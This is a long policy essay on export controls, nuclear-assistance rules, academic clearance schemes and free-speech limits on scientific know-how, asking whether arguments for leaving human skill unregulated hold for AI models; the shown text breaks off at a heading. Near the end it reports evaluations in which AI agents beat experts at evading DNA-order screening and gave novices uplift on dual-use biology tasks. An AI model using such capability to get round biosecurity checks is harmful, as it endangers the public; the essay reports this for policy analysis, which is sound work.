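Officials do not always use the power they have. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the technology for making them, but exempted deemed exports, so American companies could share this technology with Chinese employees in the United States without a licence. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, a law firm's summary of a later audit, the agencies thought that licensing could damage American innovation and that companies already had good reason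 to guard their secrets. The audit, by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024), found that the Bureau of Industry and Security had not minimised the risk of leaks to China, though it did not object to the exemption itself. The bureau had no programme for checking whether companies' internal controls worked, and had declined to draw up a plan to reduce the risk.

Nobody knows how often people break the deemed-export rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the risk at universities in 2022 and found that the bureau had not fully assessed it. GAO had made a similar complaint in an earlier study but identified no violations, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in *GAO Warns of Possible University Export Control Violations*. Universities may be complying, but violations could also go undetected because a conversation in a laboratory leaves very little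 evidence.

### American rules on helping foreign nuclear programmes

A separate set of rules, known as Part 810, binds Americans who help foreign nuclear programmes. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Conference* page explains that the Atomic Energy Act requires the department's authorisation for transfers of unclassified nuclear technology and assistance to foreign atomic energy activities, whether the transfer happens in the United States or abroad. Assistance can include advice and training, so an engineer could break the rules without sending anyone a document.

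How much permission an engineer needs depends largely on the destination. For countries on an approved list, an engineer can do much civil nuclear work under a general authorisation, without an individual decision. For other countries, the engineer needs specific authorisation from the Secretary of Energy. PolicyRisk's *U.S. Quietly Clears Nuclear Tech Exports to Thailand* reports that the Department of Energy added Thailand to the approved list in June 2026.

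*Activities requiring specific authorization*, a regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, sets a stricter rule for sensitive nuclear technology and for activities such as separating uranium isotopes, which need specific authorisation wherever they take place. The rule also covers helping foreign citizens with those activities, with exceptions for permanent US residents and protected individuals much like those in the deemed-export rules. The department's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015) was the first comprehensive update of Part 810 since 1986.

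Prosecutions are rare. In 2017 a federal judge sentenced Szuhsiung Ho, an American nuclear engineer, to two years in prison for recruiting experts in the United States to help a Chinese state nuclear company without the Department of Energy's authorisation.

### Britain's clearance scheme for students and researchers

In Britain, many foreign nationals must themselves obtain a certificate under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) before they can study or research subjects linked to weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems or advanced conventional arms. The certificate became mandatory for postgraduates in certain subjects in November 2007, according to the UK government's *The Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* (2011). The government extended the requirement to visiting and employed researchers in May 2021, as the University of Nottingham's *Academic Technology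 Approval Scheme (ATAS)* explains.

The certificate requirement does not apply to citizens of the United Kingdom, the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea or Japan.

In 2025 officials approved 28,370 ATAS applications and refused 1,343, according to the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026). They refused about 4 per cent of the students and 7 per cent of the researchers. By comparison, about 0.4 per cent of people failed the FBI check for access to select agents in 2024. Officials running ATAS have to judge where knowledge might end up, whereas the FBI mostly searches records, so the higher refusal rates don't necessarily mean that ATAS applicants were more dangerous.

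Applications have roughly doubled, from about 17,000 in 2017 to about 35,000 in 2025. Officials decide 98 per cent within 30 working days, but 670 of the applications they received between January and mid-November 2025 took longer, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025). Wendy Chamberlain, the MP for the area that includes the University of St Andrews, told the January 2026 debate about delays of up to six months. When she rang the Foreign Office, which runs the scheme, the helpline staff did not know what the scheme was. The Russell Group, an association of research universities, had told her that researchers and students elsewhere had withdrawn their applications and gone to other countries.

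In a 2023 written answer to Parliament (*China*), the UK government said it does not publish ATAS decisions by country because the scheme is "country-agnostic". That description is hard to reconcile with the list of exempt nationalities. Without a breakdown, outsiders cannot tell how refusals vary by country, and the overall totals do not show whether any refusal prevented harm.

### UN sanctions on specialised training

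The UN Security Council has applied the same idea to whole countries. In 2006 it called on states to prevent specialised teaching of Iranian nationals in disciplines that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear work or its missiles. It made a similar call about North Korea in 2009. In 2016 it made the North Korean provision binding and named the subjects, including advanced physics, advanced computer simulation, and nuclear and aerospace engineering. Later that year it added advanced materials science and several other branches of engineering.

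The Iranian provision lapsed under the 2015 nuclear agreement. Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China deny that this had legal effect.

Each state has to enforce these sanctions at its own universities, and some have enforced them poorly. In 2016 the Security Council's panel of experts reported that a UN-affiliated space science centre in India had trained North Koreans. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in 2024, which removed the main official source of such findings.

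Enforcement can also go too far. The Netherlands barred Iranians, including those with Dutch citizenship, from certain nuclear sites and master's courses unless they had an exemption. In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful discrimination because the government had not justified singling out one nationality.

### Why a brilliant student needs no extra permission

| Control | Who has the duty | What makes it apply |
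|---|---|---|
| US deemed-export rules | The employer or university sharing technology | The technology and the recipient's nationality |
| US nuclear assistance rules | The person or company giving help | The activity, the destination and sometimes nationality |
| UK clearance scheme | The foreign student or researcher | The subject and the applicant's nationality |
| UN training sanctions | Every member state | The subject and the student's nationality |

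None of these controls depends on how able the person is. A Canadian can study rocket propulsion in Britain without a certificate and a Brazilian needs one, however able either student is. British officials may consider applicants' training when they decide on an application, but it does not affect who has to apply. The closest the controls come to a test of ability is their focus on postgraduate or "advanced" subjects, which reflects the level of the course rather than the student's ability.

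Rules based on nationality are a crude substitute for judging intent, because they burden thousands of honest students and miss a citizen who plans to sell secrets. An American law has addressed intent directly since 1999. It makes it a crime to teach someone to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to further a violent crime, or knows that the student intends this. The law leaves honest teachers alone, but prosecutors have to prove what the teacher knew or intended.

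### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to do other work

When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of people who could design nuclear, chemical and biological weapons were left with little or no pay. Western governments had no power to restrict these scientists, so they offered them money. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. The center and a later sister centre in Kyiv paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, and over time supported tens of thousands of people. The US Department of Energy ran a parallel programme to turn weapons expertise into commercial products.

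These programmes singled people out for their dangerous expertise but rewarded them for it, so scientists had reason to reveal their weapons experience and even to exaggerate it.

Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less willing. This is the best evidence that the grants helped, but the survey measured only what scientists said they would consider. Grant recipients may also have differed from the rest to begin with, although the researchers tried to allow for this.

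Government auditors were less impressed. In 1999 GAO reported that only 37 per cent of the Energy Department programme's spending had reached institutes in the former Soviet Union, while about half had gone to American national laboratories. In 2001 it noted that the science centres employed people part-time and that the State Department did not monitor what they did the rest of the time. In 2007 it found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists paid through the Energy Department projects it examined had never claimed experience with weapons of mass destruction, and that some were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons.

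At least one expert seems to have taken their knowledge abroad. The IAEA reported in 2011 that a foreign specialist from another country's nuclear weapons programme had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. The mass departure that governments feared did not happen, but nobody can say how much the grants contributed, because patriotism, family ties and Russia's economic recovery also kept people at home. Russia left the Moscow centre in 2015, and the organisation moved to Kazakhstan.

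### The exemption for fundamental research

American controls on know-how do not extend to ordinary science. A 1985 presidential directive made it policy to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted and to classify them in the rare cases that required secrecy. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* described this policy in 2013, after the dispute over the bird flu experiments. It listed federal licensing of researchers who do such work among the options for Congress, but warned that all the options might reduce the number and quality of studies.

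The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines fundamental research as science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The export rules do not cover results of such research that are intended for publication, anything already published, or anything a university teaches in a course listed in its catalogue.

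The exemption covers a project's results but not everything used to produce them. If a company lends Boyd confidential technology for her experiments, she may need a licence to show it to a foreign colleague, even though she plans to publish her results. Those results can also lose the exemption if she lets a sponsor veto publication.

These rules can make it easier to publish a technique than to teach it to one person. Boyd might need a licence to teach an unpublished technique privately to one foreign engineer, but the same regulations would usually allow her to post it publicly online. This makes sense if the purpose is to protect open science and keep commercial and military secrets from rivals. It does much less to stop terrorists, who can read published work.

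### What the courts have decided about publishing

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders or licensing schemes that prevent publication rather than penalize it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

#### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

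In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. The government argued that the Atomic Energy Act made such information secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication, reasoning that the risk that the article might contribute to nuclear war outweighed the harm of wrongly restricting the magazine's speech.

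The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. *The Progressive* then published the article. Because no appeal court ruled, the case established only that one judge was willing to block the publication of technical information about the most destructive weapons. It left open whether the government can make a private person's own deductions secret.

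#### Bernstein and encryption code

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, and officials told him he needed an export licence. He sued, and a district court held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech. In 1999 a panel of appeal judges agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint.

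The full appeal court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the main question. Another appeal court held in 2000 that source code has First Amendment protection, but a third held in 2001 that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

The present export rules still reflect this dispute. They exclude encryption source code printed in a book but cover the same code in electronic form unless it meets certain conditions. They also cover a file posted online if a machine can use it directly to make a gun. In both cases, the rules are stricter for information that a machine can act on directly.

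### Whether these limits protect an AI model's output

An AI model can now do much of the explaining that these rules regulate in people. If a hosted model repeats information from textbooks and journals, the exclusion for published information should apply, because it depends on whether the information is public, not on who or what conveys it. A new result that a model works out privately for a customer has a weaker claim to exclusion, because it is unpublished and qualifies as fundamental research only if the people running the project intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions. A company's confidential project would fail that test whether or not it used a model.

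Lawyers disagree about whether the First Amendment protects AI output. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that it does. They note that developers shape a model's output and that people use models to compose their own speech. Users also have a right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by post from abroad, regardless of its foreign authors' rights.

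Peter Salib takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). Salib argues that no human is speaking when a model answers a question, because its developer usually does not know what the answer will be and has no message to convey. Salib also argues that listeners' rights cannot turn every useful output into protected speech.

In 2024, a mother sued the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but let the company raise its users' right to receive speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled in the case.

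The argument from listeners' rights is persuasive for ordinary answers, because somebody who asks how a vaccine works has the same interest in the explanation whether a person or a model supplies it. The argument weakens as the help becomes more practical and closely tailored to a crime. In 1997 an appeal court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after the publisher conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals. When an AI agent orders DNA or operates laboratory equipment, a court could treat that as conduct rather than speech, much as it would if a person did the same.

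Even if model output is protected speech, a government could restrict some of it by showing that the restriction is narrow and serves a compelling need. Detailed instructions for making a pandemic virus would be a strong candidate for such a restriction. A ban on models that are good at research in general would be much harder to defend under this test, because it would suppress a great deal of harmless speech. The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so a developer can choose to refuse dangerous requests without raising a First Amendment issue. If officials coerced the developer into refusing, the developer and its users might have a constitutional complaint.

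## Why scientific skill has been left unregulated in people

Governments have never had to justify leaving scientific skill unregulated, because hardly anyone has asked them to restrict it. Even the Maryland group wanted to license only people who did certain kinds of research. But the controls governments do use imply an argument for leaving skill alone, which has five premises.

- Materials. Skill does serious harm only through materials or acts that the law already regulates.
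- Scarcity. Skill is rare and slow to acquire, and part of it is tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to convey in writing.
- Motive. People who have the skill rarely want to cause mass harm.
- Deterrence. Colleagues, police and intelligence agencies can notice the few who do, and the law can deter or punish them.
- Sorting. A licence based on skill would do a poor and expensive job of separating dangerous people from harmless ones, because the same skill serves cures and weapons.

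The conclusion is that a state should not place extra restrictions on people merely because they are very good at science.

### How the premises fit together

The premises about materials, scarcity, motive and deterrence all concern the size of the danger, and their effects multiply:

expected attacks = skilled people × share who attempt mass harm × chance of getting what they need × chance that nobody stops them

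Suppose that 100,000 people in a country have the skill to make a biological weapon, and that each decade one of them tries to, with a one in ten chance of getting the materials and an even chance of escaping notice. The expected rate is then 0.05 attacks per decade, or one every 200 years. If easier training made the skill ten times as common, the rate would rise to one every 20 years. The government could restore the original rate by making the materials ten times harder to get. A country can therefore offset widespread skill by controlling materials tightly, and mediocre policing matters less if few people want to kill.

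The scarcity of scientific skill also supports the premises about motive and deterrence, because someone who spends ten years becoming a virologist has a career to lose and works under supervisors who might notice something wrong. If people could learn the same skill in a weekend, all three premises might weaken.

The premise about sorting concerns the remedy. If licensing could identify the one dangerous person at no cost, even a tiny risk would justify it, so the conclusion depends on this premise. The conclusion also requires the other four premises to keep the danger small between them, because a state that suffered frequent massacres would accept a crude and expensive licence if it prevented some of them. Any one of those four could be false without undermining the conclusion if the others were strong enough.

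The argument covers only deliberate harm, not unforeseen results such as the lethal mousepox virus.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo included scientifically trained people who wanted to cause mass harm. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* traces its growth from a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s to about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse and later taught that only members would survive it. After the cult's humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary election, he decided to bring about the apocalypse himself.

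The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Seiichi Endo, who ran its biological programme, had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a physician. Yet the cult's biological attacks between 1990 and 1993 apparently injured nobody. Its attacks with the nerve agent sarin, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killed more than 20 people and injured thousands.

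For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Yuki, Hough and colleagues interviewed and corresponded with the cult's former leaders. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led the project, thought that practical experience explained much of the difference between the cult's biological and chemical programmes. He said at the launch that people need "a hands-on feel" to grow bacteria, whereas a trained chemist can "follow the recipe", according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) from CNAS, the think tank that published the study. This supports the premise about scarcity for biology but much less for chemistry. Bleek adds that the cult's bungling contributed about as much to the biological failure as the difficulty of the task did, so a more competent group might get further.

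The premise about materials was not entirely true in Japan at the time. The country did not specifically outlaw making and possessing sarin until April 1995, weeks after the subway attack. Legislators responded to the gap by regulating the substance but did not regulate chemists.

The evidence from Aum about motive is mixed. Only about a dozen members carried out the crimes themselves, and many who staffed the weapons facilities probably did not know what the facilities were for. But the dozen included educated people who became violent gradually after joining, so a licensing board that assessed them when they qualified would probably have found nothing wrong.

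The police missed several chances to stop the cult. In 1989 the cult murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell from a cult building, and police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack. Ordinary law enforcement still had some effect. When police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the cult feared a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police did not know about. It resumed its biological work in 1992.

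### A. Q. Khan

Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan. He later used an international network of experts, suppliers and front companies to supply enrichment technology to Iran, Libya, North Korea and possibly other countries, according to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005). His motives included money and hostility to Western control of nuclear technology. Most of his main partners were well-off Westerners who wanted money and exploited gaps in export law, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2006) summary of reporting by the journalist Steve Coll.

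The premise about motive is too narrow, because none of these people needed to want a massacre. People will help spread weapons for profit, or build them because their government asks. Most people in the Soviet biological weapons programme were doing a job. A national licence would not have stopped them, since the state issuing it would also have been their employer. Pakistan would hardly have refused Khan a licence, because it regarded him as a hero.

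Deterrence also failed with Khan. A Dutch colleague, Frits Veerman, warned about him in the 1970s and lost his own job. American intelligence tracked Khan for more than two decades, but the network survived until investigators seized centrifuge parts on their way to Libya in October 2003. The Washington Times (2004) reported that Khan confessed on television the next year and that President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him. The authorities kept him under house arrest but never charged him, according to Brown Political Review's *AQ Khan's Deals for the Bomb*.

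The case supports the premise about materials more strongly. Libya bought components as well as designs, and together they came close to a working enrichment system, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION*. The designs alone would have been much less useful, and officials could intercept a shipment of parts but not Khan's knowledge.

### Tacit knowledge in weapons programmes

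Much of the evidence that dangerous skill is scarce comes from research on how weapons programmes learn. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, of the University of Edinburgh, interviewed nuclear weapons designers at two American laboratories and summarised their findings in a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* They report that physicists on the wartime Manhattan Project expected design to be the easy part once they had the plutonium or enriched uranium, but the laboratory that designed the bomb ended up needing several thousand staff.

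In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American atomic bomb. Soviet physicists, with Stalin's full support, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. They also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the delay was not due only to a lack of tacit knowledge. But Britain took longer than the Manhattan Project too, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

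Mackenzie and Spinardi concluded that people could, to some extent, uninvent nuclear weapons. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and if they died without training successors, later designers would have to relearn much of the work. Mackenzie and Spinardi also warned that a group willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

An American experiment in the 1960s showed how far public information could take people with the right education. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the Livermore weapons laboratory chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They had a credible design within about three years, but they never had to build it. Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that,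 besides a design, a state that wanted to build a bomb would need nuclear material, processing plants, specialists in several fields, money and somewhere to test.

For biology, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes with Aum's. Her later article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes how a Soviet institute sent its anthrax weapon to a factory in Kazakhstan for production. Although the factory had samples and extensive written instructions, it took five years to make the weapon and needed the original designers to work beside its staff. Some of the missing knowledge belonged to individuals, who may not have known they had it, and some belonged to the team as a whole, so it disappeared when the team split up.

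Openly published science can be hard to repeat for the same reason. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), by Eden, Egert and colleagues, a set of reviews of the book, Egert notes that one of the disputed bird flu experiments took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, while the published account was eight pages long.

According to Patel's account of a 2013 talk, Kathleen Vogel, who has studied the same history, argued that intelligence analysts focus on written knowledge and forget tacit knowledge, and so can exaggerate a threat. In *AI and bio-threat assessments*, she still thinks that tacit knowledge mattered in past programmes and that weapons made with AI's help remain a distant possibility.

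These studies give good evidence that the need for tacit knowledge slows weapons programmes, but not that it stops them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself rejected a reviewer's suggestion that governments might let enemies waste money on biological weapons, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both succeeded in making them. She counted only weapons that could cause mass casualties, so she left out a religious group in Oregon that made hundreds of people ill with salmonella in 1984, an attack that required much less skill. The historical programmes worked largely on agents such as anthrax, which does not normally spread between people, so they are weaker evidence about contagious diseases.

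### Whether automation and services erode the barrier

The usual reply is that technology keeps turning tacit skill into something people can buy. In 2009 the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye called synthetic biology, which aims to make living things easier to engineer, a "sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, quote this view to dispute it. They cite studies of an international genetic engineering competition in which students' experiments kept failing even though the teams typically had considerable help from senior academics. One student gave up laboratory work after a few weeks because there was no time to learn the basics.

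Commercial services have since taken over some of the manual work. At a cloud laboratory, a customer writes an experiment as computer code and robots carry it out. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Laboratories in the cloud* (2019), the average experiment at one such company cost $25. Customers don't have to learn to handle tiny volumes of liquid, but they still have to work out why an experiment has failed, which is often the hardest part.

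Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think people have always overrated tacit knowledge. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. The example is a useful warning, but it comes from chemistry, where Danzig also thought hands-on experience mattered less. For biology, the evidence from people fits what Revill and Jefferson call a "partial erosion" of tacit knowledge by information technology.

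Automation can also make people easier to monitor. Someone who works by hand in a private laboratory may leave few traces, whereas a cloud laboratory's customer leaves an order and a payment record. A provider that checked customers and their experiments could replace some of the protection that scarce skill used to give. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists noted that providers did not necessarily know what their customers were doing. At the time, the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, was considering options that included industry self-regulation and new export controls.

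### Why a licence based on skill would sort badly

In the earlier example, requiring skilled people to hold a licence would burden all 100,000 of them in order to reach one. Officials could add a check on character, but it would have the same weaknesses as the vetting that, if the FBI was right, missed Bruce Ivins.

A test of general ability would also poorly predict who could do harm. Scientists cannot easily move between specialities, as Endo, a virologist, found when he tried to work with bacteria. Large weapons programmes depend on teams whose members may not seem exceptional individually.

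Examiners also could not look for a distinct set of weapons skills. In her reply to the reviewers, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that several attempts to separate civilian from weapons work in biology have failed, because almost everything a weapons programme uses also has legitimate purposes. Nuclear technology has clearer milestones, but the training overlaps there too. In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) reports that five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory. South African scientists learned mostly peaceful nuclear technology abroad, and their government later used such expertise to build weapons.

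Carrigan found that successful nuclear states almost always relied on their own scientists, many of whom had trained abroad, and almost never recruited foreigners. A licence that became stricter with expertise would have restricted senior scientists most, although the students who came to learn from them mattered more.

The downsides of such a licence are harder to estimate because no country has tried one, but it would at least discourage people from becoming very good at work that produces vaccines and treatments. The premise about sorting is still the best supported of the five, because it holds for chemists, biologists and physicists and does not depend on how well the police do their job.

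### Freedom of inquiry

Many people would defend the freedom to become skilled even if licensing reduced the risk. They would say that a state wrongs Hannah Boyd if it restricts her merely for becoming an outstanding microbiologist, since understanding something harms nobody and she has done nothing else to justify it. They would also object to letting a government decide who may become an expert, because it could use that power to decide who is qualified to contradict it. In 1948 the Soviet authorities suppressed genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's theories and drove many geneticists from their posts.

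International law partly supports this view. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) commits states to respect the freedom "indispensable for scientific research". Germany's constitution also protects freedom of research, yet German microbiologists need permits to work with pathogens. The philosopher Hans Jonas defended a similar distinction in 1976, arguing that experiments are actions and so should not have the same immunity as thought. His argument justifies rules on experiments and materials, but it gives no reason to restrict people merely for having scientific skill.

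A stronger reply is that most people accept quarantine. The state may confine someone with a deadly infectious disease, even though that person has done nothing wrong, because the danger to others is so great. If exceptional skill were as dangerous, the innocence of skilled people would not by itself rule out restricting them. Restrictions might even protect freedom overall, because people killed in an attack lose all their freedom.

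This reply shows that freedom of inquiry is not absolute, but it does not justify licensing scientists. An infection can spread whatever the patient wants, whereas Boyd's skill does no harm until she uses it. Quarantine usually ends within weeks, but a restriction based on skill could last the rest of her career. Officials are also supposed to confine people only when milder measures will not work, and one milder measure, controlling pathogens, already exists.

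### How much depends on principle and how much on scarcity

Respect for inquiry has not stopped governments from restricting learning that they thought was closely related to weapons. They have barred people of some nationalities from advanced courses, and the United States has claimed the power to keep a private citizen's own deductions about nuclear weapons secret.

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home from common materials. He argues that preventing disaster would then require much more intrusive policing. Controls on materials would be useless and the skill would no longer be scarce. If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, a country of 50 million would contain 50 such people. Any government would very likely remove the method from textbooks, even if it valued free inquiry.

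The principle that people should not be restricted merely for their skill has mainly influenced what governments regulate. It gives them a reason to control pathogens and experiments before they consider restricting people, and that reason would remain if skill became common. But governments have been able to stop at controlling pathogens and experiments because few people have the skill to do great harm, and most of those few still need materials that are hard to get. The freedom of skilled scientists therefore depends more on the scarcity of skill and materials than on a principle that governments would uphold whatever the consequences.

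## Whether those reasons hold for AI

Scarce skill and hard-to-get materials limit the danger from human scientists, but they may not limit the danger from AI models. A developer that has trained a model can run thousands of copies, and some of what models discover is dangerous without any physical material. The premises about materials, scarcity, motive, deterrence and sorting vary widely in how well they hold for models.

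### Materials and code-breaking

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. Someone looking for a flaw in it needs research ability and a computer. In 2026, AI models began to find flaws that human experts had missed.

In July, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published two attacks found by its Mythos Preview model. A researcher and the model worked together for a week on the first, against HAWK, a digital signature method that NIST was considering as a standard. The second was against a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, and the model found it without human help after a researcher had set up the model's surrounding software. Anthropic stressed that neither attack affected any system in use, since nobody had deployed HAWK and the full AES cipher remained unbroken. HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's evaluation, according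 to *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026), a blog post from the security company Entrust.

On 30 November Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had found a quantum algorithm for some hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. As the problems get bigger, the computation it needs grows much more slowly than experts had expected. Two American cryptography standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on hard lattice problems. Governments have been choosing new standards like these because a large quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to do some calculations far faster than ordinary machines, could break much of today's cryptography.

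The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, examined the result. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) classes the algorithm as quasi-polynomial. If n is the size of the blocks that make up a lattice, the cost of an exponential attack grows like 2ⁿ, while the cost of a quasi-polynomial attack grows like n raised to the power log n. Leaving out constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 has these effects:

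exponential attack: 2²⁵⁶ → 2⁵¹² operations

quasi-polynomial attack: 2⁶⁴ → 2⁸¹ operations

The attack's constants are very large, though. CIRG estimated that using it to break even the weakest version of either standard would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Previously known attacks would need much less computation and are still far from practical. The standards also keep n at 256 and add blocks to increase security, so an attack whose computation grows more slowly with n does not directly weaken them. CIRG expected someone to improve the attack soon but advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

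*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic showed drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks before publishing. Three companion papers strengthened confidence in a slower kind of lattice cryptography, so the project produced attacks on some systems and support for others.

Other discoveries affect cryptography already in use. On 2 December American security agencies said AI companies had told them of such findings, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Neither company has published the methods. Both now plan to move their own systems to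 the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

The law still covers harmful acts in cryptography, such as using a flaw to read a bank's messages, but officials have no material to list, count or lock up. The lattice attack is a partial exception, since it would need a quantum computer far larger than any that exists. For other flaws, the main protection is to replace the cryptography before an attacker finds the same weakness, and replacing it across the internet takes years.

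In biology, an attacker still needs an organism, but AI can help them get one. In a benchmark that Chan and colleagues describe, every AI agent tested outperformed the median human expert at designing DNA fragments, evading screening of DNA orders and programming laboratory robots. In follow-up experiments, a robot running scripts from an OpenAI model assembled DNA with the expected sequence. But no published study had shown an AI model designing a new human pathogen that worked when scientists built it. Controls on pathogens and DNA therefore still protect people, but they have to withstand more capable attempts to get around them.

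### Scarcity and the trials with novices

Tests of AI models in virology have cast doubt on the idea that dangerous expertise is scarce. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, measures how well people and models can fix problems in laboratory experiments. Each question requires picking out all the correct statements from a list, so someone guessing on a list of ten would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. Virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1 per cent, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8 per cent. It beat 94 per cent of the experts, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. People usually learn troubleshooting by doing experiments, so the result suggested that models had picked up some knowledge once thought to be tacit.

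A high score does not show that a model can help someone else do the work, so researchers also measure uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a task compared with other tools, usually an internet search. Early trials found little uplift. OpenAI tested 100 people with its GPT-4 model and found at most a mild effect, which could have been due to chance. An exercise by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI. Results changed as models improved. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2025 trial in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave 2.53-fold uplift. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second International AI Safety Report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not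 rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

#### Work on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology to solve eight sets of difficult problems on a computer. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to work either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

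Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts on three of the four problem sets that both groups attempted. The experts had no AI and at most 30 minutes a question, so this comparison may favour the novices. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not make full use of the models.

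#### Work in a laboratory

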